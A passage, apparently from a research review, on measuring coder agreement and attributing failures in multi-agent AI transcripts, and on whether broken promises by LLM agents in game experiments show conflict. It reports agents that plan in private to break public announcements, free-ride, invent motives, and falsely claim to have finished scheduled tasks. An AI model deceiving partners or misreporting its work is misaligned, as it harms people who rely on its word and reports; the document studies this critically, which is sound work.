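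A similar problem arose in the leadership game, where leaders wrote "same as before" but the models could not see what had happened earlier. The researchers recommend that people code part of every dataset. When they simulated checking a random tenth of the bargaining conversations, kappa for the troubled category fell below 0.60 in 97% of the samples, so a small check would almost always have revealed the problem.

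When a category is rare, a few disagreements can produce a low kappa even though the coders agree on almost every episode. Baranski and colleagues use this "kappa paradox" to explain a kappa of 0.257 for one category in the leadership game. Their published rates suggest that the models and the assistants also disagreed about which messages belonged in the category. The models applied the label to about 33 of the 361 messages and the assistants to about 14, and a kappa of 0.257 implies that both applied it to only about 7 of the same messages. Using the models to count that category would give more than twice the human total.

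Using more models is a limited safeguard. A single run of a single model scored 0.726 against the assistants, only slightly below the 0.750 for all fifteen runs combined. Two runs of the same model agreed almost perfectly (0.959), and runs of different models agreed with each other more (0.821) than two assistants did (0.668). The models were also unanimous on 845 of the 1,147 codes on which the assistants disagreed, so agreement among models is a poor sign that a message is clear.

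### Why good agreement can still mislead

Baranski and colleagues built a small mathematical model to show how a program could pass the first criterion and fail the second. Suppose that half of all messages are promises and that every assistant labels 90% of them correctly. If two assistants make their errors independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 82%

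Now suppose that a program tries to imitate one assistant and gives the same label 82% of the time. Kappa is 0.64 for both pairs, so the program seems as good as a second assistant. But the program is right only when it copies a correct label or miscopies a wrong one:

0.82 × 0.90 + 0.18 × 0.10 = 75.6%

These extra errors weaken the measured link between messages and actions. In 2,500 simulated datasets, a true promise raised the chance of a particular action by 15 percentage points. The median estimate was 14.8 points with the true labels, 11.8 with the assistant's and 7.6 with the program's. When the program met the first criterion, it failed the second 36% of the time, nearly always because the analysis found a link with the assistant's labels but not with the program's.

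Nobody has shown that language models imitate assistants in this way. A program that labeled the messages independently and was right 90% of the time would also agree with the assistant 82% of the time, and it would weaken the link no more than the assistant does. Researchers can't use kappa to distinguish this program from one that imitates the assistant, but they can do so if they have some messages whose correct labels they know. Those messages would also let them correct their estimates for the errors.

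### Tests that leave out the hard cases

Agreement also depends on which messages researchers include in the test. Çelebi and Penczynski gave four models the full codebooks written for people, and the models matched the human labels on 82–88% of items across three tasks. One task was to find promises in a public goods game, and the other two were to judge how many steps ahead a player was reasoning. All three tests included only items on which both human coders had agreed.

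Results from Baranski and colleagues suggest how much it matters to leave out messages that people code differently. Their models disagreed with the assistants' majority on 4.3% of codes when the assistants were unanimous, but on 30% to 44% when they were not. Suppose people disagree about a fifth of the messages in a dataset, and a model scores 50% on that fifth and 85% on the rest. Its score on the whole dataset would be 78%. The omitted fifth probably includes many hedged promises and bare "ok"s.

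The 82–88% is also raw agreement, not corrected for chance. Kappa does correct for chance. For a coder who is right 85% of the time on each of two labels, kappa is 0.70 if the labels are equally common and 0.46 if one of them applies to only 10% of messages.

Haman tested 59 models on 1,000 artificial social media posts and kept only posts that three stronger models had labelled unanimously. The best cheap models matched those labels 97–99% of the time. Haman says the results apply only to clear cases. Even among these, one small model got 4% of the difficult sarcastic posts right. Threats phrased as friendly advice could cause similar trouble, because their literal wording also differs from their meaning.

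Çelebi and Penczynski also found that the choice of model explained most of the variation in accuracy when coding promises, but that the detail in the instructions mattered about as much as the choice of model when coding levels of strategic reasoning. They attribute this to promises being familiar from everyday language, whereas levels of reasoning are a technical idea that is probably rare in training data. Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably make up for missing instructions. "Miscoordination" and "conflict", in the senses used here, are technical terms too, so a model that codes promises well from a one-line definition may need much more guidance to code the causes of a breakdown.

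### Failure types in AI agents' transcripts

Transcripts of AI agents at work are much longer than the messages in these experiments. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 150 transcripts, which averaged over 15,000 lines. They came from five systems in which several agents share a task, such as writing a program. The paper lists 14 failure modes, now known as MAST, in three groups: poor specifications and system design, misalignment between agents, and problems with checking the work or deciding when to stop.

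Cemri and colleagues report a kappa of 0.88 among three expert coders. In the first round, the experts each coded the same five transcripts and reached a kappa of only 0.24. They then rewrote, merged, split and deleted categories until they agreed. They scored 0.92 on five new transcripts and 0.84 on five more, which average 0.88. The improvement shows that clear definitions can greatly increase agreement, but these three experts had settled the definitions together. Newcomers with only the written codebook might agree less.

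Cemri and colleagues also gave the definitions to OpenAI's o1 model. It agreed with the experts 89% of the time, with a kappa of 0.58, and missed 38% of the failures they had found. Adding examples raised kappa to 0.77 and reduced the share of missed failures to 23%. The researchers then used the model to label the remaining transcripts. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes a later collection of 1,642 transcripts from seven systems. A language model labeled these too, so the published failure rates include its errors.

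Even a correct MAST label may not show why the agents failed. In one transcript, a phone agent did not tell its supervisor what kind of username a login required, and the supervisor did not ask. After a few more attempts, the supervisor gave up. Coders can easily agree that the agents failed to share information, but they may not be able to tell whether the phone agent thought the supervisor already knew, which would be miscoordination, or had lost track of the requirement, which would be a competence failure.

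MAST is less informative about conflict, because it comes from systems whose agents work together under shared direction. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) proposes a separate list of categories for agents that represent different people and hold private information. Some of MAST's categories mean something different in that setting. For example, a buyer's agent that withholds the highest price the buyer would pay serves the buyer well, but a coder looking only at the exchange of information might record a failure.

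### Naming the agent and the step

Other researchers ask a model which agent caused a failure and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) presents Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 systems. It defines a decisive error as a step that would have turned the failure into a success if the agent had got it right, and counts the earliest one if there are several. The best accuracy in 2025 was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

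Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested five commercial models on Who&When. The failures come either from teams that a program assembled, with transcripts of about 9 steps, or from a team that people designed, with transcripts of about 29 steps. The percentages of correct answers were:

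| Model | Agent, short transcripts | Step, short transcripts | Agent, long transcripts | Step, long transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62 | 51 | 57 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65 | 52 | 68 | 36 |
| Sonnet 5 | 57 | 43 | 68 | 29 |
| Opus 4.8 | 62 | 46 | 79 | 39 |
| Opus 5 | 67 | 51 | 82 | 36 |

The scores for long transcripts are all multiples of 1/28, which suggests that the test set has only 28 transcripts and that Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 differ by just one of them in the last column. The difference between the scores for naming the agent and naming the step is much larger. Some of the wrong answers are close to the correct step. *DeFA* (2026) reports tests in which one method found the exact step in 27.2% of cases and came within three steps in 60.9%.

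Zheng and colleagues argue that models contain more information about the error than their answers show. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small open models. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the classifier found the right step in 47.6% of the short transcripts, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14.3%. Part of this advantage may come from learning what labelled errors typically look like, because the classifiers were trained on correctly labelled examples and the model was not.

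The labels in such datasets are also less certain than they appear from the scores. The three experts who labelled Who&When were unsure about 15–30% of their own judgements, and discussed those cases until they all agreed. The annotators in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) followed a similar procedure, and all the final labels are unanimous. Unanimity after a discussion doesn't show that the annotators would have agreed without it.

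*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) kept the disagreements between its experts. Three experts separately marked every step they thought had contributed to each of 289 failures. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. These figures imply that if one expert marked a step, the chance that a given other expert had marked it too was a little under half. Experts can disagree because they would have done the task differently. One may think that an agent should have searched the web first, while another sees nothing wrong with starting by writing code.

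In and colleagues conclude that models had scored badly mainly because earlier tests accepted only one answer. The researchers ran each model three times, ranked the steps by how many runs had named them, and compared this ranking with how many experts had marked each step. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on the short transcripts, compared with 0.31 for random guessing, and 0.44 on the long ones, compared with 0.13. The models found many of the steps that worried the experts. But this score does not measure exact accuracy, and 0.44 is far from 1, so the single-answer format of the earlier tests explains only part of the difficulty.

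### Failures with a planted cause

Researchers can avoid disputes over the label by causing the failure themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failures. To build it, researchers inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed, so they know which step caused each failure.

Planted errors can leave traces that reveal them. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined 311 runs of an agent that plays text games. In 310 of them, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error because of how the makers had resumed the run. A program could find the error in those runs by choosing the last step with any reasoning. Another program, which scored the words of each step without comparing steps, found all 311 errors.

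GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found only 56–59% of the errors in these runs, and they did not appear to rely on where the reasoning stopped. Models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, while the untrained ones lost at most 9. The trained models had learned to recognize how the errors were planted, which does not help them find errors that arose naturally.

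Xu and Gao used a second dataset to compare planted failures with natural ones. A program that looked only at the words of the current step found 65.7% of the planted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. The two kinds of failure also came from different tasks (every coding failure was planted, for example), so planting may not explain the whole difference. Still, when researchers create causes of failure in a laboratory to estimate how often a sign appears under each, the frequencies they find may not hold elsewhere.

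Partial credit can also make a useless answer look good. On another benchmark, where the task is to name all the agents at fault, GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% with partial credit, and blaming every agent every time scored 49.2%. When only the exact set of agents counted as correct, GPT-4.1 scored 20.7% and blaming everyone scored 1.5%.

### Why a cause is harder to label than a message

Agreement on message types and accuracy in finding errors are different measures, and choosing among 29 steps is harder than choosing between "promise" and "no promise". But chance does not account for the gap. A random guess among 29 steps is right about 3% of the time, and correcting for this, as kappa does, lowers a score of 36% to about 33%, compared with an average kappa of 0.75 for message types.

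One reason for the gap is that coders can judge a message's type mostly from the message and the few lines before it, but to identify a cause they must also judge what would have happened otherwise. To decide whether a step was decisive under Zhang and colleagues' definition, a coder has to imagine the agent getting it right and then work out how the rest of the run would have gone. Two careful coders can imagine different continuations. Automated coders have the same trouble. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that different language models disagreed about the cause of failures even when they received identical information.

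A failure may also have several causes, and correcting any one of them would have prevented it. The login task might have succeeded if the phone agent had mentioned the username or if the supervisor had asked about it. Coders who treat the earliest error as the cause would blame the phone agent, but that rule is a convention for choosing one label. A codebook for causes should let coders name more than one and say how confident they are in each.

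Finally, identifying the agent and the step that caused a failure doesn't establish the agent's motive. If all the coders agree that a group's project failed because one player gave 0 in the third round after promising 5, all three causes of breakdown are still possible.

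## Does a broken promise show conflict?

When a player promises 5 and gives 0, the natural reading is that the player cheated. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. The agent promised to do something.
2. The agent and its partners understood the promise in the same way.
3. The agent could have kept it.
4. The agent did not keep it.
5. The agent gained by not keeping it.

The conclusion is that the agent preferred its own gain to the outcome the group could have reached together, which would make the breakdown a conflict.

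Any of these premises may be false in a given case, and the conclusion may be false even when all of them are true. An agent that forgets to pay its share of a bill has broken a clear promise it could have kept, and has more money as a result, but it didn't break the promise to keep the money. The argument works only if the agent broke the promise in order to gain. A transcript seldom shows that directly, so the analyst has to rule out the other explanations.

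### Promises that nobody made, or that meant different things

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi and colleagues assigned each model's announcement so that every model would face exactly the same situations. A program told each model what it had "publicly announced", listed the other players' announcements and asked for its choice. The models never promised anything themselves, so none had a reason of its own for its announcement. A person given an announcement in this way might reasonably feel free to ignore it.

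Other promises are real but vague. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a public goods game in which five AI agents each receive 20 tokens a round and share 1.6 times whatever they contribute. A program turned vague public statements into numbers, so a hint at a high contribution, such as "I believe in cooperation", might become a promise of about 17.5 tokens. The researchers counted a message as deceptive if the contribution differed from the promise by more than 5 tokens or 25%. An agent that said "I believe in cooperation" and then contributed 10 tokens could be counted as deceptive.

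Conditional promises cause a similar problem. In a private message, a Qwen agent in the same study offered to contribute 10 tokens "if you do the same". The researchers found numerical promises by pattern matching. A pattern that ignores the "if" would record a broken promise whenever Qwen gave less than 10, even if its partner had also given less. The researchers checked only public messages for deception, so this offer was not miscounted, but agents can word public offers in the same way.

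### Promises that the agent could not keep, or forgot

A chatbot with no scheduler can't keep a promise such as "I'll remind you tomorrow", because it won't run again until the user writes. Tang, Shen and colleagues (*Empty Commitments*, 2026) call such a promise an empty commitment. They gave 293 requests for later action to four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. When the models had no tools and no information about their own limits, 37.2% of their replies contained an empty commitment. Another 8.7% falsely reported that the job was already done, so 45.9% failed in total. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in 4.4% of its replies.

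An automated checker produced these figures, and it tended to label messages as promises when human annotators had labeled them as refusals or questions. After discounting all such disagreements, Tang and colleagues estimated that the open models' failure rate was at least 31.5%. The figure for GPT-6.1 Sol is less certain because GPT-6.1 Sol was also the checker.

These broken promises are competence failures, and the effect of one remedy supports that reading. When the researchers added a few sentences stating, without any advice, that the model could not act between messages or remember past conversations, the open models' failure rate fell from 45.9% to 25.0%. If the models had been trying to mislead users, learning about their own limits would have given them no obvious reason to stop.

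The same text did not help when the models had a scheduler. In that version, the open models made 7.6% of their promises without using the tool that would have carried them out, even after the researchers excluded replies that mainly asked for a missing detail, such as the time. The models could have kept these promises, and they gained nothing by breaking them.

An agent may also intend to keep a promise but forget it before the time comes. Tang and colleagues mention two recent benchmarks, PM-Bench and TriggerBench, that test whether language models act on an intention at the right time. In *Trust and Promises over Time*, Ederer and Schneider (2022) had people play games, some with a three-week delay between a message and the sender's chance to honour it. Communication, mostly promises, raised cooperation by about 50% with or without the delay. But participants were asked to make the later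 choice, which may have reminded them of their promises.

### Broken promises caused by mistrust

An agent can break a promise to protect itself, even if the promise is clear and the agent remembers it and is able to keep it. In the weakest-link game, a player earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own effort. Suppose all the players have promised an effort of 5, but one of them thinks the lowest effort among the others will be 0 with probability *p* and 5 otherwise.

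If the others keep their word, the player's own effort *e* is the lowest in the group (or ties for it), so the player earns 3*e* − 2*e* = *e*. If one of the others gives 0, the player earns −2*e*. The average is

(1 − *p*) × *e* − *p* × 2*e* = *e*(1 − 3*p*)

The best effort is 5 when *p* is below 1/3, because the bracket is positive, and 0 when *p* is above 1/3, because every unit of effort then loses money on average. No player profits from another's loss. If one player drops from 5 to 0 while the others keep their promises, that player loses 5 and each of the others loses 15.

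The formula also shows that, with these beliefs, partly keeping the promise is never the best choice. A player who promised 5 and gives 3 may have expected someone else to give 3, or may have misunderstood the payoffs.

A doubt of one third about the group can come from much smaller doubts about each member. If the partners decide independently, a player in a group of three should keep its promise only if it thinks each partner is at least 82% likely to do so, because 0.82 × 0.82 is about two thirds. The threshold rises to 90% in a group of five and 96% in a group of ten. A player who is 85% sure of each partner would keep its promise in a group of three but break it in a group of five, without being greedier or more suspicious.

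In the three-player public goods game, a player gains 0.5 for each token withheld, whatever the value of *p*, so a broken promise is better evidence of conflict. It is still not proof, because some people contribute only when they expect others to.

### Broken promises caused by too much trust

In the volunteer's dilemma, promises can fail because the players trust each other. At least one player must volunteer, or everyone loses 5. A volunteer earns 0, and a player who stays out while someone else volunteers earns 1. Suppose three players all promise to volunteer. Each then reasons that the other two will keep their promises, so a third volunteer is unnecessary. All three drop out and lose 5 each.

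Let *q* be the probability that nobody else volunteers. Dropping out earns (1 − *q*) − 5*q* = 1 − 6*q* on average, which is better than 0 if *q* is below 1/6. A player can therefore choose to drop out without completely trusting the others to volunteer. For example, a player who thinks that each of two partners has a 40% chance of dropping out puts *q* at 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, just under 1/6, and drops out too.

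The breakdown was closer to miscoordination than to conflict, although all five premises may seem to hold because each player hoped to gain. Each would have volunteered if it had known what the others were going to do, because getting 0 is better than getting −5. The players also had a small dispute about who should give up the extra 1.

### What nine models did with assigned promises

Shi and colleagues tested nine models on six games, each with three to five players. Three of the games were the weakest-link, public goods and volunteer's games. In the fishing game, a lake's fish stock collapses if the players together catch too much. In the El Farol game, a bar is pleasant only if fewer than half of the players go. In the diner's dilemma, friends split a bill equally, so anyone who orders an expensive dish makes the others pay for part of it.

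The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases on average, with rates from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers sorted these deviations by their effects on the player and on the group, assuming that everyone else did as announced. They also measured how often a model made each kind of deviation when it had the chance. The last column of the table shows each kind's share of all deviations in the three-player games, calculated from the published rates.

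| Deviation | Player | Group | Rate when possible (%) | Share of deviations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | Does not lose | 72.9 | 52 |
| Selfish | Gains | Loses | 38.4 | 27 |
| Altruistic | Does not gain | Gains | 27.7 | 6 |
| Sabotaging | Does not gain | Does not gain | 19.3 | 15 |

Shi and colleagues count all of these as lies, but in only about a quarter of them does an agent break its word to profit at the group's expense. In one example from the fishing game, a player has announced a catch of 2 and the other two have announced 4 each. The total of 10 is one too many, so the lake would collapse and everyone would get nothing. If the player takes 1 fish instead of 2, it saves the lake and earns 1, but this still counts as a lie.

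The labels can also mislead in the other direction. When three players who promised to volunteer all drop out, each broken promise counts as "win-win", because each player would have gained 1 without hurting the group if the other two had stayed. The researchers acknowledge a related problem in the volunteer's dilemma, where the "sabotaging" label can cover a player who was trying to free-ride and misjudged what the others would do.

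The deviation rate also depends on which announcements the researchers assigned. In the diner's dilemma, where the expensive dish is always better for the person who orders it, half of the announcements were "cheap". GPT-5 deviated in exactly 50% of cases at every group size, the same rate as a model that always orders the expensive dish.

Keeping an assigned promise isn't clear evidence of goodwill either. Qwen3-30B deviated least of the models. But in 81% of all cases in the three-player weakest-link game, it kept to its announcement when a win-win deviation was available. Some of those announcements committed it to effort that lowered its own payoff and could not help anyone, because another player had announced less. Shi and colleagues found that such missed opportunities were concentrated in games that required more arithmetic, which suggests that some of this apparent honesty was a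 failure to find the better move.

### Did the models know that they were breaking a promise?

The researchers then had GPT-5.1 read the models' explanations for 20,428 deviations and score how aware each explanation was of the broken promise. The totals across all models were:

| Score | What the explanation contains | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No mention of the announcement | 49.6 |
| 2 | The announcement, but not the departure from it | 4.3 |
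| 3 | The change of plan, in neutral words | 29.8 |
| 4 | Words such as "lie", "defect" or "break promise" | 4.7 |
| 5 | Strategy, secrecy or the chance that others will deviate | 11.5 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly maximising their payoffs without reflecting on their promises. If so, most of these deviations were not lies in the ordinary sense.

However, two small models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, account for much of this result. They got the lowest score on more than 80% of their deviations, and without them, the share of explanations that ignored the announcement falls from 49.6% to 37.5%. The prompt also asked for only brief reasoning, so a model could have noticed the broken promise without mentioning it. Models also had little reason to discuss an announcement they had not made.

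The highest score is no better as a sign of conflict, because explanations with opposite motives can receive it. In one fishing game, the program assigned Claude Sonnet 4.5 an announcement of 0 fish, and Claude caught 5. Claude explained that it had announced 0 to encourage the others to catch more, but it had made up this motive, since the program had written the announcement. In another game, the program assigned it an announcement of 2, and it caught 0, explaining that it could not trust the others' reported total to be final. Both explanations received the highest score, 5, although the first describes exploiting the other players and the second describes caution.

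A third explanation for a broken promise is a simple mistake. Qwen3-30B was assigned to announce a catch of 0 fish, and its recorded catch was 5. Yet it argued for keeping its commitment and concluded, "Thus, 0 is optimal." Either the model chose a number that contradicted its reasoning, or its answer was recorded incorrectly.

### When models write their own announcements

Shi and colleagues argued that models willing to break an assigned promise would probably also break their own. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by members of the same group, allows a rough check of this claim. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose an action.

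In the weakest-link game, GPT-5.2 departed from its own announcements 15.3% of the time, whereas GPT-5 had departed from assigned ones 83% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 did what it had announced in all 1,000 of its choices in that game. The two studies used different models and rules, which limits the comparison, but it gives little support to the idea that a model's treatment of assigned promises predicts how it will treat its own. An agent that writes its own announcement can announce what it intends to do.

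In other games, the models almost always broke their word. In the diner's dilemma, GPT-5.2 deviated in 96.7% of cases and Llama 4 Maverick in 98.4%. The agents had already planned more than 96% of these deviations in private, so forgetting and sudden doubts can't explain them. The GPT agents ended up ordering the expensive dish every round and earned 2 each. The Llama agents' deviations helped everyone, because they announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one. They earned 2.99 each, almost the maximum of 3 that a whole group can earn by cooperating.

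The case for conflict is much stronger for GPT-5.2. With five diners, switching to the expensive dish raises the player's payoff by 3.8 and lowers each of the others' by 1.2, whatever they order. GPT-5.2 planned the deviation, could have done otherwise and stood to gain. The main reservation is that the experimenters told every agent to maximise its own outcome, so they supplied the preference for gain. Their planning prompt also asked separately what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

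GPT-5.2 behaved differently in the volunteer's dilemma, where only 4.5% of its broken announcements were planned. Most came after it had seen the others' announcements, as one would expect from a player who hears several people volunteer and decides it isn't needed. The rate rose from 10% in the opening round to between 33% and 38% by the fifth. Shi and colleagues suggest that the model was learning to free-ride.

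Agents in mixed groups may again differ in what they take a message to mean. When one Llama agent joined four GPT agents in the diner's dilemma and announced first, it earned 0.82 a round and they earned 2.37 each. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced it, as if announcements were binding, while the others ordered the expensive dish regardless. Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to different conventions about what an announcement means. But an agent that considers announcements meaningless and one that hopes to exploit a trusting partner would both order the expensive dish, so the agents' actions alone can't show which explanation is right.

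### Why people keep their promises

In some experiments, a broken promise has few innocent explanations. Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, had pairs of students exchange messages before a computer chose one of them to make a decision. That student could either keep 14 euros or take 10 and roll a die that would probably pay the partner. This was the same choice the second player faced in Charness and Dufwenberg's trust game.

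In this experiment, a broken promise is good evidence of conflict. A student who had promised to roll only had to click a button to do so. The decision came soon after the conversation, which the student could reread, and the partner had no move to make, so the student had nothing to fear from them. Over eight rounds, students who had promised to roll and were still matched with the same partner made 309 decisions, and in 82 of them (27%) they took the 14 euros instead.

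The partners had much weaker evidence. They learned only their own payoff, which was zero one time in six even when the student deciding kept the promise. When a partner got nothing after that student had made a promise, the die roll was the cause about 32% of the time.

Vanberg wanted to know why students kept their promises in the other 73% of cases. They might have cared about keeping their word, or they might have felt guilty about disappointing someone who expected money. To separate the two motives, he gave half of the deciding students a new partner after the conversation. These students could read the messages their new partner had received, but the new partner did not know about the switch. If guilt about disappointing people was the motive, students should have rolled just as often for a new partner who had received a promise from someone else. But students who had promised their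 first partner rolled for such a new partner only 54% of the time.

Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa (2021), in *Promises and Partner-Switch*, repeated the test in Charness and Dufwenberg's original game, in which only one player sends a message, and got the opposite result. Students who had made a promise rolled 74% of the time for the person they had promised, 70% for a new partner who had received a promise from someone else, and 59% for a new partner who had received no promise. The drop from 74% to 70% was not statistically significant, but the drop to 59% was. In this version, students responded to what their partner had reason to expect.

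Vanberg's students wrote back and forth and often exchanged promises, so Di Bartolomeo and colleagues suggest that they were honouring agreements, whereas a one-sided promise works by raising the recipient's expectations. The researchers also acknowledge that students in Jena and Rome may follow different norms.

If people keep one-sided promises mainly to avoid disappointing others, someone who believes nobody is counting on them may break a promise they would otherwise have kept. They still choose the money, but partly because of a belief that may be false. To explain why the promise was broken, the analyst would need to know what the speaker thought the hearer expected.

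Promises may also reveal who was trustworthy to begin with. Ismayilov and Potters (2016), in *Why Do Promises Affect Trustworthiness, or Do They?*, found that people who promised were more trustworthy than those who did not, even when the experimenters never delivered the message. When they ran the game without allowing promises, average trustworthiness did not fall. If people who would have cooperated anyway are more likely to promise, conflict is less likely among people who promise than among those who do not.

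### Conflict without broken promises

The Rome experiment shows how much an analyst could miss by looking only for broken promises. Students who kept the same partner took the money in 26% of the 204 decisions they made after promising to roll, and in 71% of the 120 they made without a promise. Roughly six in ten of their selfish choices (about 85 of 138) therefore broke no promise. In the comparable part of Vanberg's experiment, the share was about three in ten.

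Grok 3 seems to be an extreme case among AI agents. Seyedin and colleagues report that it contributed something in only 16% of its turns but that only 0.9% of its promises were deceptive, so they describe it as defecting honestly. A count of broken promises would make it look like a reliable partner. Qwen Plus, which contributed nothing in the same basic game, broke 13.3% of its promises across the study.

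But the two figures for Grok come from different conditions. It contributed 16% of the time in a version without messages, where it had no opportunity to break a promise. The 0.9% covers all the experiments, most of which allowed messages and many of which had a manager who could punish low contributors. In another experiment without a manager, Grok contributed in 4.5% of its turns when the agents could not talk and in 95% when they could send public messages, giving an average of 19 of its 20 tokens. An agent that only wanted to keep its tokens would have had no reason to change so much. Grok may have held back in the games without messages because it expected the others to do the same.

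The results of the silent games also changed when that condition was repeated. Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed in 96% of its turns in one experiment and 55.5% in the other. Each condition had only five games, so these rates are rough.

The follow-up by Shi and colleagues contains a clearer example of honest defection, in which the same agents kept talking throughout. They put one Claude agent in a group of four GPT agents to play the diner's dilemma. In the first round, both models nearly always announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, with deviation rates of about 90%. By the fourth round, they announced the expensive dish and ordered it, so the deviation rate was zero. The agents' ratings of their trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5. Each agent earned 2 a round throughout, though each could have earned 3 if all of them had ordered the cheap dish.

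## Does a failed plan show miscoordination?

A broken promise makes people suspect bad faith, but a failed plan more often makes them suspect a misunderstanding. Suppose one agent supplies the figures for a budget and another writes the summary. The figures turn out to be in dollars, while the summary refers to euros. There are at least four possible histories:

- The agents made no plan. Neither of them mentioned the currency.
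- The plan was ambiguous. They agreed on "local currency", but each had a different country in mind.
- The plan was clear, but one agent misapplied it. They agreed on euros, and the first agent forgot to convert the figures or converted them wrongly.
- One agent never meant to follow the plan. It agreed to use euros, but its own client wanted dollars.

The first two histories show miscoordination, and the fourth shows conflict. The third shows miscoordination if the agent wrongly believed that its partner would convert the figures, and a competence failure if the agent tried to convert them itself and got the sums wrong.

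Each of the first three leaves a typical trace in the messages, but an unwilling agent can leave the same trace:

| History | Usual trace | How an unwilling agent could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | Nobody raises the point, or a question gets no answer | It ignores the question |
| Ambiguous plan | Both agree, then make statements that can't both be true | It accepts loose wording that leaves it free to choose |
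| Clear plan, misapplied | An agent restates the plan correctly, then does something else | It agrees, deviates and calls this a slip |

A single trace of this kind is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, but a series of mistakes can be more informative. If an agent's honest mistakes are independent and as likely to help it as to hurt it, there is only about a 1% chance that at least nine out of ten will help it, so an agent with that record probably isn't just confused.

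### An ambiguous plan between willing partners

Some tasks make the fourth history very unlikely. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a language model the same small maze, with about half of the squares hidden on each copy's map. The two had to agree on every move, and neither could gain by leading the other into a wall. The researchers tested 32 models and, as a control, also gave both half-maps to a single agent to see whether it could combine them. Nearly every model did worse with a partner than alone, so the difficulty of the maze does not explain the drop.

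In one conversation, two copies of grok-3 wrote coordinates in different orders without detecting the mismatch. The first put the row first, and the second put the column first. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so the agents seemed to understand each other.

The first agent suggested moving right to (1,2), which was open on its map. The second objected that (1,2) was a wall, but it meant the square that the first agent would call (2,1). The first agent apologised, accepted that (1,2) must be a wall despite its own map, and agreed to move down to (2,1), which was the actual wall.

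A coder who counted proposals and acceptances would record a successful agreement. But one agent called a square open and the other called it a wall, which is evidence of ambiguity because they could not disagree if they meant the same square and had read their maps correctly. The first agent had also reported (2,1) as open when its map did not show that square, so the exchange includes a competence failure too.

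Davidson and colleagues found that pairs of weaker models did much better when a stronger model took the first few turns for one of them. We would expect this if early misunderstandings persist through a conversation, but the stronger model may also have made some of the difficult moves itself.

### Two agents editing one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied more realistic work, using 652 programming tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents add different features to the same program. They work on separate copies and see only their own feature's description, but they can message each other at any time. The benchmark then merges their edits and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if all the tests pass.

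The researchers chose features that should be compatible. For each group of features, they wrote a single solution that implemented all of them and passed every test. They also gave both features to one agent, and ran pairs with the messages switched off. The percentages of tasks completed were:

| Model | One agent | Pair without messages | Pair with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3 | 27.9 | 27.9 |
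| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1 | 27.3 | 25.9 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2 | 14.9 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 21.6 | 14.7 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6.3 | 3.4 | 4.6 |

Messages made no significant difference, although the agents spent up to 20% of their actions on them. Plans, questions and updates each made up about a third of the messages.

Many of the pairs' failures may have had little to do with coordination. Across the five models, single agents failed 2,221 of 3,260 attempts and pairs failed 2,702, so dividing the work added 481 failures overall. In the version of the study presented at a conference in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues looked separately at tasks in which each agent could implement its own feature alone. The best models still failed about half of these as pairs. Under the same constraints, pairs of human developers completed nine in ten tasks, while the agents completed three in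 ten. Poor programming is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### Agreeing where to edit, but not what to write

Git, the program that software developers use to combine their work, reports a merge conflict when two people have changed the same block of text in different ways. The conflict is between the edits rather than the agents. Two fully cooperative agents can cause a merge conflict, and a hostile agent can delete its partner's work without causing one.

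Messages reduced merge conflicts. With an ordinary merge, GPT-5 pairs completed 20.4% of tasks when they could message each other and 13.9% when they could not. The researchers then repaired simple conflicts automatically, first by keeping both agents' text and then by using a small model trained to resolve them. After these repairs, pairs completed 27.9% of tasks with or without messages, so the messages had mostly prevented conflicts that software could fix anyway.

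Planning early was also associated with fewer merge conflicts. Khatua and colleagues found conflicts in 29.4% of runs in which the first turn contained a plan, and in 51.5% of the others. The agents chose whether to start with a plan, so the difference may partly reflect better models or easier tasks.

One failure shows why avoiding clashes was not enough. Two agents were changing a function that groups items, such as users by city. Agent 1 had to add a setting, "case_sensitive", that controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities. They should count as the same by default, so the correct default was False. Agent 2 had to add a setting that reverses the order of the groups. Both settings belonged in the same block of code, so Git would report a merge conflict if each agent changed the block separately.

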